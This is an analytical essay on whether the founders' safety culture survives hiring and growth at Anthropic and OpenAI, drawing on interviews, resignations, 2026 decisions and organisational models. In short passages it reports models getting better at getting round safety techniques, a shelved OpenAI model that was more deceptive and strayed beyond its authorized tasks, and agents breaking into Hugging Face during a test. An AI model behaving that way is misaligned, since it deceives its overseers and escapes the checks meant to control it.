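Anthropic tries to protect its culture by testing for it in interviews. Fore, citing Axios, writes that the company's culture interviews ask candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Meyer, in *Mission as Management*, takes a different wording from a *Time* profile, in which the interviewer asks whether candidates would be willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic decided not to release models because it couldn't guarantee they were safe.

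The question about willingness comes closer to testing for a safety culture than the question about happiness. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy if the stock went to zero. Hardly anyone would be, but an engineer who dreads losing her savings could still vote to stop, while another could answer cheerfully because he doesn't believe the stock will ever collapse.

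Both questions are easy to answer well, because a candidate has no stock to lose yet. Candidates also have a large financial incentive to do so. Staff software engineers were being offered base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, and some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through the hiring process. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview coaching company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars to earn $200,000 more "makes sense". The coaching covers the whole process, including technical tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that candidates rehearse their views on safety. But the question about the stock is now public, so anybody can prepare for it.

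Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told ABC News that the company also wants people who communicate well and are kind, compassionate and curious, according to Business Chief. These are good qualities in a colleague, but a hospital or a hotel could look for them too. An interviewer might easily take a candidate's warmth and thoughtfulness as a sign that she would put safety first.

The interview might instead work mainly by changing who applies. A company that asks such a question warns applicants that it might really give up their money, and those who hate the idea can go to a competitor. The question would then improve the mix of applicants even if nobody ever failed it. Anthropic hasn't published how many candidates fail the interview, or whether those who do well in it later behave differently, so outsiders can't tell how much it achieves. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that the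 money will also make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission.

### What newcomers learn

Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, covering products, the AI industry and geopolitics. He also answers questions and posts his thoughts on the company's internal chat. He said this has helped everyone "feel the mission" and trust that their colleagues are there for the right reason.

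This is a sensible aim. Like the shared history in Weber's experiment, a talk that most of the company attends gives thousands of people something in common. But Weber's subjects had watched others make costly choices, whereas Anthropic's recruits mostly hear the chief executive describe them. Amodei also has the strongest motive to believe that his efforts have worked.

Independent impressions partly support him. In *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Manthorpe concludes that employees' warnings about AI are sincere, and writes that these warnings come from the top and are repeated throughout the organization. According to Meyer, all technical staff, from new recruits to founding executives, have the same title, so that arguments count for more than rank. If this works as intended, it should help a junior engineer who wants to question a launch, but it may be harder to maintain among 5,300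 people, most of whom have never met.

People can sincerely repeat the founders' words while those words come to serve a new purpose, as in the social venture that De Cuyper and colleagues followed. Amodei told Kahn that safety is still the company's "highest-level focus", and that it has "synergies" with selling to businesses, which value trust and reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, said customers want to know whether the model does what they asked. That is part of safety, and the commercial incentive should help it last. But a bank that wants accurate spreadsheets has no particular interest in whether Anthropic delays a model that might help someone build a weapon, so a recruit who learns about safety from customers will learn only about the part that customers value.

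The culture may also have no influence on much of the work, because models do it. By late 2025 Claude drafted about 90% of Anthropic's code, though engineers checked it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company added that the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. As models take over more of the work, fewer employees are in a position to notice something odd and mention it.

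The same filing gives a little evidence of what staff believe, because it acknowledges that concerns about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) exist even "within our organization". Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Most companies would try to keep such concerns out of a document meant to sell shares. But lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and "within our organization" could mean a dozen people or most of the staff.

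### Who has left Anthropic

Anthropic has kept its staff better than OpenAI. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. All seven of Anthropic's founders have stayed. This suggests that Anthropic is a good place to work, or that people expected its shares to rise. The evidence doesn't show whether the minority who leave are the most or the least committed to safety.

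Even with good retention, early employees become a small share of a company that grows this fast. If Anthropic had 200 people in late 2023 and kept losing a fifth of those remaining every two years, about 143 would be left by late 2026, less than 3% of the staff.

Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that both companies have had prominent resignations tied to safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organization, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of any particular failure.

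Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that 100 million people saw (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had given up his equity to leave about ten weeks before the listing. He told her that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. On the day of the listing, he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

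*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. At many companies, a senior employee who agreed with such an accusation would soon lose their job. Hubinger's reply suggests that the founders' fears were still respectable at Anthropic and that people there could express them. Alternatively, open agreement may do the company little harm if it doesn't lead to any change. Hirschman's doubters in the Johnson administration could also speak freely, because their objections were predictable.

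So Coxon's resignation could mean that the company still attracts people who would give up a fortune over safety, or that it is losing them. Both could be true, and a handful of resignations among thousands of employees can't show which matters more. It is just as hard to know what to conclude from the former employees who told Nolan that Anthropic had struggled to hold on to its culture. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

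### Decisions that set safety against speed

If the founders' values still govern these companies, the companies should be cautious even when it hurts their business. Four decisions in 2026 allow at least a rough check of this.

#### Anthropic drops a pledge

In 2023, when it was still small, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company blamed competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, while critics saw a move away from the identity its founders had built it on. *Time* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

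The company's defence is stronger than it may sound, because its founders planned to stay near the front and show that a careful company could succeed, not to stop whenever AI became dangerous. A company that halts alone while others carry on can't do that. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. On this view, the founders gave up a particular rule to keep to their original strategy.

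Still, this is about as fair a test of an imprint as either company's history provides. The commitment was written, specific and made in the company's early years, and it disappeared when circumstances changed. A promise to stop only when ahead is much weaker, because any company in a close race can believe it is behind. Newcomers don't seem to have caused the change, since the founders were in charge. This fits the evidence from start-ups whose founders died, where founders were more often the ones who changed course.

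#### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

That same month, Anthropic refused to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, because such purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decided, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere.

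This decision shows that Anthropic's leaders would accept a serious loss of revenue for a principle. But it concerned what customers may do with a model, not how quickly Anthropic builds the next one. A company could refuse to allow surveillance and still train dangerous models too fast. Within a month of this decision, the leaders also loosened their commitment on another founding concern.

#### Anthropic delays training

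On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

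A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace its development alone. The delay partly contradicts that reading, since the company did not wait for its rivals to agree. It also lends some credibility to Amodei's promise to the crowd at the listing, reported by NPR, that the company would take as long as necessary.

The sacrifice may be modest, though. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The decision could still be sincere, because six weeks of extra security work could be worth far more than the lost time. But it is limited evidence of what the company would do if caution meant falling a year behind. And because a founder announced it, we learn little about whether the other 5,300 people would have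 insisted on it.

#### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

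OpenAI held back a model that it was almost ready to sell, even though it had lost many of the people who worried most about safety. Perhaps enough of the original concern survived in its tests and procedures, just as the founders' blueprints in the Stanford study still shaped how firms were organized after the chief executive had changed. Or perhaps the staff who replaced those who left cared about safety too.

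But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. During a security test in July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another failure of that kind would have been disastrous. Customers also don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have shelved the model as ordinary quality control. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the wait was short. Altman told a conference that month that the race between AI companies is "a bad thing" and that more caution is needed, according to NPR. He had also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing.

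Differences in staffing don't fully explain these four decisions. Anthropic, which has kept all its founders and retained staff better than OpenAI, weakened its best-known safety promise and later delayed a model. OpenAI shelved a model after years of safety-related resignations. The pressures on each company at the time probably explain the decisions at least as well as staffing does.

### The limits of two cases

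Founders still lead both companies. Altman runs OpenAI with Brockman, and Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. A cautious decision at either company could therefore reflect a culture that would outlast its founders, or only the current preferences of a few powerful people. The difference will show only when the founders leave, and Anthropic's founders have set up the company so that they don't have to leave soon.

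The two companies aren't independent cases either. When Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, he made OpenAI's staff a little less committed to safety on average and Anthropic's a little more so. Some of Anthropic's apparent success in keeping a safety-minded staff may come from being the obvious place for OpenAI's dissenters to go. Anthropic can't rely on this forever, and its own dissenters, such as Coxon, who went to a protest, have nowhere similar to go.

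The largest gap in the evidence is that no public series records what the staff of either company value, or how this has changed. Outsiders know only roughly how many people work at Anthropic and how long recruits stay. Anthropic already asks candidates a suitable question, about their willingness to lose their stock. It could ask current employees the same question anonymously every year and publish the answers grouped by when people joined. If each new group started out less willing than the one before, hiring would be diluting the culture. If members of the same group became less willing over time, the cause would be socialization or the stock itself, provided that the most committed hadn't left.

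## Whether founding and sorting make culture a cause in its own right

Suppose Anthropic published such a survey, and each year's recruits were as willing to lose their stock as the previous year's. A sceptic could reply that this hardly matters. If pay, ownership and authority determine what a company does, it would make much the same decisions with quite different staff, and anyone who wants to predict those decisions should study its charter and pay plan.

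Imprinting theory and the attraction-selection-attrition model suggest a three-premise argument against the sceptic: founders differ in their values for reasons other than incentives, hiring and departures preserve those differences, and the preserved values change decisions even where incentives are equal. If all three are true, culture is a cause in its own right, and two companies with the same rules can behave differently because different people founded them.

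### Do founders differ for reasons other than incentives?

Li and colleagues think a founder's background can show what causes a culture because "founders are not selected", whereas a board picks a chief executive who suits the company. In their data, founders whose families came from countries with high *uncertainty avoidance*, a discomfort with unpredictable situations, tended to create companies with higher culture scores, and a company's pay plan can't have caused its founder's ancestry.

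But investors do, in a sense, select founders. If a hundred groups with different values try to start AI companies and investors fund the ten that promise the fastest growth, the funded founders will hold similar views about speed because of the investors' incentives. This selection narrows the differences between founders but doesn't remove them. Anthropic's founders and the leaders they left at OpenAI faced much the same market and still disagreed about how to respond to it.

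A founder's background could also affect the organization entirely through its structure. A founder who dislikes uncertainty may write more rules, and those rules might produce all the effects that seem to come from her values. So this premise is probably true, but by itself it gives the argument little support.

### Do hiring and exit preserve the difference?

The evidence for sorting among ordinary staff is modest, but Li and colleagues also examined 2,942 changes of chief executive, using surnames to infer each person's attitude to risk. Companies with higher culture scores tended to appoint people whose names came from more uncertainty-avoiding countries. Chief executives who matched their company badly were more likely to leave within three years. Surnames are a crude guide to values, but random errors of this kind would normally hide a pattern rather than create one.

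It is harder to tell what keeps the sorting going in the same direction. Lasting differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation in culture scores, compared with 13% for differences between chief executives. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of founding imprints. But anything that stays constant at a company contributes to the 86%, including its ownership, industry and usual way of paying people, so the figure could reflect a persistent structure just as well as a persistent culture.

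### Do values change decisions when incentives are equal?

*Employee Selection as a Control System* (Campbell, 2012) summarizes several theories that predict that choosing people with the right preferences is a useful substitute for incentives when an employer finds it difficult to tie rewards to output. Safety work is like this because an employer can't count the accidents a tester has prevented, and so can't pay for each one the way it can pay a salesperson for each sale.

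A change at a large American logistics company came close to a direct test. The company was changing its *relational contract*, the unwritten understanding between managers and staff, while leaving formal practices and incentives as they were. Blader, Gartenberg and colleagues found in *The Real Effects of Relational Contracts* that drivers' productivity was an eighth of one percent higher at sites with the new understanding. They call the effect of such understandings first-order, although the number is small. The study concerns values that managers had recently introduced, so it doesn't show that values inherited from founders would have the same effect.

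Li and colleagues studied chief executives who had spent at least three years at each of two companies, and found that the culture of the old company helped to predict policies at the new one. They seem to have brought something of the old culture with them, even though their incentives had changed. But a board that wants a particular policy may look for a chief executive from a company known for it.

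### The case for structure

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argues in *The use and abuse of culture* (2018) that structure creates culture. His example is the devotion to punctuality on railways. Large numbers of people work to keep the trains on time, and top managers see the figures twice a day. Supervisors interrogate drivers who arrive late, and in extreme cases fine or suspend them. So the railway didn't need to look for people who already loved punctuality. An inquiry into a crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales identified the culture of punctuality as one of the causes, because the driver had been speeding to make up time.

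In a safety-minded company, the argument goes, pay determines who applies, owners' demands determine whom managers want to hire, and the distribution of authority determines whose objections succeed and therefore who gives up and leaves. A fall in the share of committed staff would then be one step in how the pay plan works. There is good evidence that pay can sort people. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44% when the Safelite Glass Corporation began paying workers by the piece. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and some of the rest came from hiring more productive workers and keeping the best ones.

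Ted Baker, who chairs the body that investigates safety failures in England's health service, makes a similar argument about hospitals. For thirty years, inquiries have called for cultural change, but the same failures have recurred. In *Culture follows structure*, Baker (2026) concludes that staff who keep quiet about risks are adapting rationally to the system they work in, and that governments should make safety management systems compulsory.

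Both arguments depend partly on definitions. Hopkins defines culture as an organization's collective practices, so a monitoring system that changes what drivers do has by definition changed the culture. The drivers' values may not change, but he thinks they usually do, because people dislike acting against their beliefs. He gives the example of drivers who buckled their seat belts to avoid fines and came to think that belts save lives. Baker's list of structural features includes some that look at least as much like culture, such as leaders who "asked hard questions" and staff who believed that raising a concern would make a difference.

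### Carrying an effect and having none

Even if structure produces culture, culture may still matter. It could be a *mediator*, a cause that transmits the effect of another cause, like the wire between a light switch and a lamp. If someone cuts the wire, the switch no longer lights the lamp. Or culture could have no effect, like a speedometer needle, which the car's motion moves but which doesn't slow the car if someone bends it.

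Let S measure how strongly a company's structure favours safety, C how committed its staff are, and D how cautious its decisions are. In the simplest case,

C = aS + u

D = bC + cS

where u is the part of culture that doesn't come from the current structure, such as a lasting influence of the founders. Putting the first equation into the second gives

D = (ab + c)S + bu

If b is zero, culture has no effect on decisions. If b is positive but u is zero at every company, culture transmits part of the effect of structure, and an outsider who knows a company's structure can predict its decisions without knowing its culture. Culture is a cause in its own right only if both b is positive and u differs between companies.

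Hopkins and Baker need only claim that u is small. Neither treats culture as having no effect on behavior. Hopkins, for example, describes a new worker who goes without his safety harness because his workmates mock him for wearing it. Managers have reason to care about culture even if it is mainly a mediator. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is 0.2. The total effect of structure is then 0.5, of which 0.3 passes through the staff. If a rush of hiring brings in people whose values don't respond to the company's rules, so that a falls to zero, the effect of the same rules falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

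### How people and structure shape each other

Jackson and Chung quote Schneider as saying that "the attributes of people" are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Hopkins holds the opposite view, that people become careful because a thick rulebook is properly enforced.

Both views can be right at different times. Careful founders let testers stop a release. The rule attracts people like Ruth, the software tester, and she and her colleagues defend it when new managers want to weaken it. The same process can also weaken the culture, in the way Hirschman described, once managers have shortened the reviews.

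Besley and Persson (2017), in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, modelled a loop of this kind. Managers belong to one of two groups with different ideas of what the organization should do. If enough of them share the leader's aims, she lets them decide, because they know their own divisions better than she does. Otherwise she decides everything herself. Junior managers tend to join the group that is doing better. If μ is one group's share of the managers, its share in the next generation is

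μ + 2μ(1 − μ)(G − ½)

where G is the chance that a junior manager finds that group the better one to belong to. The group grows when G is above a half. Managers also care about colleagues in their own group, which makes a large group more attractive than a small one, so a modest lead can grow until everyone belongs to it.

Suppose one group of managers favours caution and the other speed, and conditions call for caution in 40% of years. The larger a manager's group, the more she cares about it, up to twice as much as she cares about herself. In the version of the model where the leader always decides, the tipping point is 70% cautious managers if everyone works equally hard. A company that starts with 75% cautious managers ends up with only cautious managers, and one that starts with 65% ends up with none, although both have the same rules and face the same market.

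The two companies would still make the same decisions, however, because the leader makes them all. Their cultures would matter only if she delegated. The authority that staff have therefore helps determine whether their values affect anything, and in the full model those values also influence how much authority staff get. The process can also lock in a bad culture. Besley and Persson's example is IBM, whose share of the computer market fell from 60% in 1970 to 32% in 1980, partly because a company built around mainframes had missed the growth of smaller machines.

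#### Who chose the founders' structure?

Hopkins traces structures to the priorities of top leaders, and those priorities to pressure from regulators, shareholders, markets and the public. This works well for an old railway, but the founders of a start-up write many of the rules themselves. Investors don't usually ask for a trust whose members have no stake in their profits, so Anthropic most likely has one because its founders wanted it. In that case, even a complete structural explanation of the company's conduct would lead back to what a few people valued in its early years.

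Founders don't choose everything, though. OpenAI's founders wanted a non-profit laboratory but came to need investors' money, and every leading AI company has to compete with its rivals' pay. Founders' values probably explain the unusual parts of a company's structure better than the parts it shares with its competitors.

A structure that founders chose freely doesn't prove that culture matters now. Abbe gave Zeiss to a foundation, which could keep constraining managers who don't know his reasons. In that case, his values are the original cause, but they take effect through the legal structure, and the values of current staff may add nothing.

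### Van den Steen's model of shared beliefs

A culture can also arise without anybody trying to create one. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) assumes that people disagree about the best way to do things, and that a manager's results depend on her employees' decisions. Shared beliefs then arise because managers screen applicants, applicants sort themselves, and people at the same company learn from the same experience.

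Suppose a company can check its products by long reviews or by quick automated tests, and only one of these methods finds the serious faults. A product checked by the right method is worth 100 to the manager, and any other is worth nothing. If she is 80% sure that long reviews are right, she expects 80 from an employee who will choose them and 20 from one who will choose quick tests, so she would pay up to 60 more for the first. A manager equally sure of quick tests would pay the same premium for an employee who will choose those. If either manager were only 55% sure, the premium would fall to 10, which is why strong beliefs at the top produce a stronger culture.

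Applicants make a similar calculation. An applicant who believes in long reviews, and whose pay would depend on how the company does, will prefer colleagues who carry them out.

The manager then tells everyone to use long reviews, and they all learn from the results. Suppose one employee expects long reviews to work 80% of the time and another expects 20%, each as firmly as if she had watched ten products. After 30 more products, of which 21 turn out well, they expect 72.5% and 57.5%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 60 points to 15. Staff at a company that used quick tests would have learned about quick tests instead, so beliefs can converge within each company while still differing between the two.

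Van den Steen shows that a culture formed in this way can survive turnover, and that it should be stronger in older and more successful firms and among more important employees. In the model, two managers with identical incentives can end up with different staffs who make different decisions, which supports the view that culture is an independent cause. But the model assumes the initial disagreement, so it shows that this could happen without providing evidence that it does.

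This account also supports the view that culture is not a cause in its own right. The manager screens employees for their beliefs only because they have the authority to make decisions and she has a stake in the outcome. A successor with different beliefs would begin to build a different culture. And because success strengthens shared beliefs, a successful company's strong culture may be a result of its success.

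The learning stage teaches staff little about rare disasters. If each release carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, a company has a 97% chance of getting through 30 releases unharmed, so a clean record barely changes the beliefs staff arrived with.

Outsiders can't easily infer those beliefs from how staff behave. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, show why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values, and find that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. At a company where a job is worth millions, staff could keep rebuking hasty colleagues long after most of the staff had privately stopped worrying. The norm would still restrain people for a while, but probably not for long once someone influential had questioned it.

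### Three thought experiments

The two sides make different predictions about three imaginary changes.

| Change | If values have their own effect | If structure determines conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Same staff, new pay plan | Decisions change little at first | Decisions soon follow the new incentives |
| New staff, old pay plan | Decisions change with the staff | Newcomers soon act like their predecessors |
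| Same rules, different founders | The companies go on behaving differently | The companies grow alike |

*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with teachers in Rwanda that comes close to the two changes that involve pay. In randomly chosen labour markets, the researchers advertised jobs with performance pay, a bonus of about 15% of a year's salary for the best fifth of teachers. In other markets, they advertised a fixed bonus with the same average value. Once the recruits had their posts, the researchers unexpectedly reassigned the pay plans among 164 schools, so some teachers who had applied for one plan worked under the other. A signing bonus ensured that nobody was worse off because of the change.

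In the second year, performance pay raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations, and there was no sign that the effect depended on which advertisement had attracted the teacher. The structural side predicts this result for similar staff under a new pay plan.

Teachers attracted by performance pay gave away less money in a game designed to measure their motivation, but under the same pay plan they taught at least as well as the others. Including the change in who applied raised the plan's total effect only from 0.16 to 0.20. Staff with measurably different values therefore did the job about equally well, which again supports the structural explanation.

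But the bonus rewarded attendance, lesson planning, classroom teaching and pupils' results, all of which the researchers could measure. Values should matter more in work that nobody can check, and among the health promoters Deserranno studied in Uganda, the more socially motivated did perform better. Neither the teachers nor the health promoters had to give up a large sum for the sake of safety.

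The logistics company again comes closest to the case of identical rules and different founders. It had been moving its sites, in stages, from individualistic values to values based on teamwork. In *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2020) studied the effect of showing truck drivers their own performance results, randomizing where the company posted them. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*, drivers responded positively at sites with the old values and negatively at sites with the new ones.

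The same practice therefore had opposite effects in different cultures, which is hard to explain by structure alone. The two equations above are also too simple, since a rule's effect can depend on the existing culture. But the company's own programme had changed the values, so the sites may have differed in other ways, and no founder was involved. A proper test would follow several companies with the same pay, ownership and division of authority, but with founders who had different priorities, until well after the founders had left. OpenAI and Anthropic can't provide this test, because they differ in who controls them and their founders are still in charge.

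### What an outside judge should count

A regulator, insurer or large customer has to decide how far to trust a company without working there. Evidence about founders and hiring deserves the most weight when it bears on a decision that rules can't specify and outsiders can't see, such as whether an engineer mentions an odd test result next month, and when the people in question will still be there to make it. The evidence should also have required a sacrifice from somebody, so a release that the founders held back at a loss is stronger evidence about them than a published interview question.

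The value of such evidence falls with time. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a company's present leaders would hold back a dangerous model, but a 50% chance that their successors would. Suppose also that the present leaders have a 5% chance each year of losing control for good. The chance that the company would hold the model back is then 88% after one year and 64% after twenty. A rule that raised the chance that successors would hold it back to 80% would add 1.5 percentage points to the company's overall chance after one year, but 19 after twenty.

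To count as structure, a rule has to bind people who want to break it. Anthropic's leaders were able to drop the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its founders could dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust with enough shareholder support. Outside observers should treat such arrangements mainly as evidence of what the founders want, even though they look like structure.

An outsider with power can do better. Shell was worried about the high death rate in Korean shipyards when it ordered a large vessel from one of them. Hopkins says its contract required that if anyone died, the senior manager in that area would lose their job at once. After the first death, the manager was dismissed, and behaviour in the yard changed immediately. He gives no figures, and managers who fear for their jobs may also hide accidents, but the rule didn't depend on the values of the people it was meant to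 restrain.

When one failure could kill a great many people, someone judging a company can't wait to find out whether its founders' values have lasted. It is safer to assume that people who care only about profit will one day control the company, and to ask what would still stop them. Under that assumption, the founders' sincerity and the quality of the hiring offer no protection, and only rules that the new leaders couldn't repeal should count as safeguards.

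Someone must also have the means to act on those rules. A few months before the accident at its Texas City site, BP taught its workers to look for early signs of danger. Hopkins found that they became quite good at it and sent in reports, but that the company had set aside no extra resources to deal with the reports, and the workers soon lost faith in the scheme.
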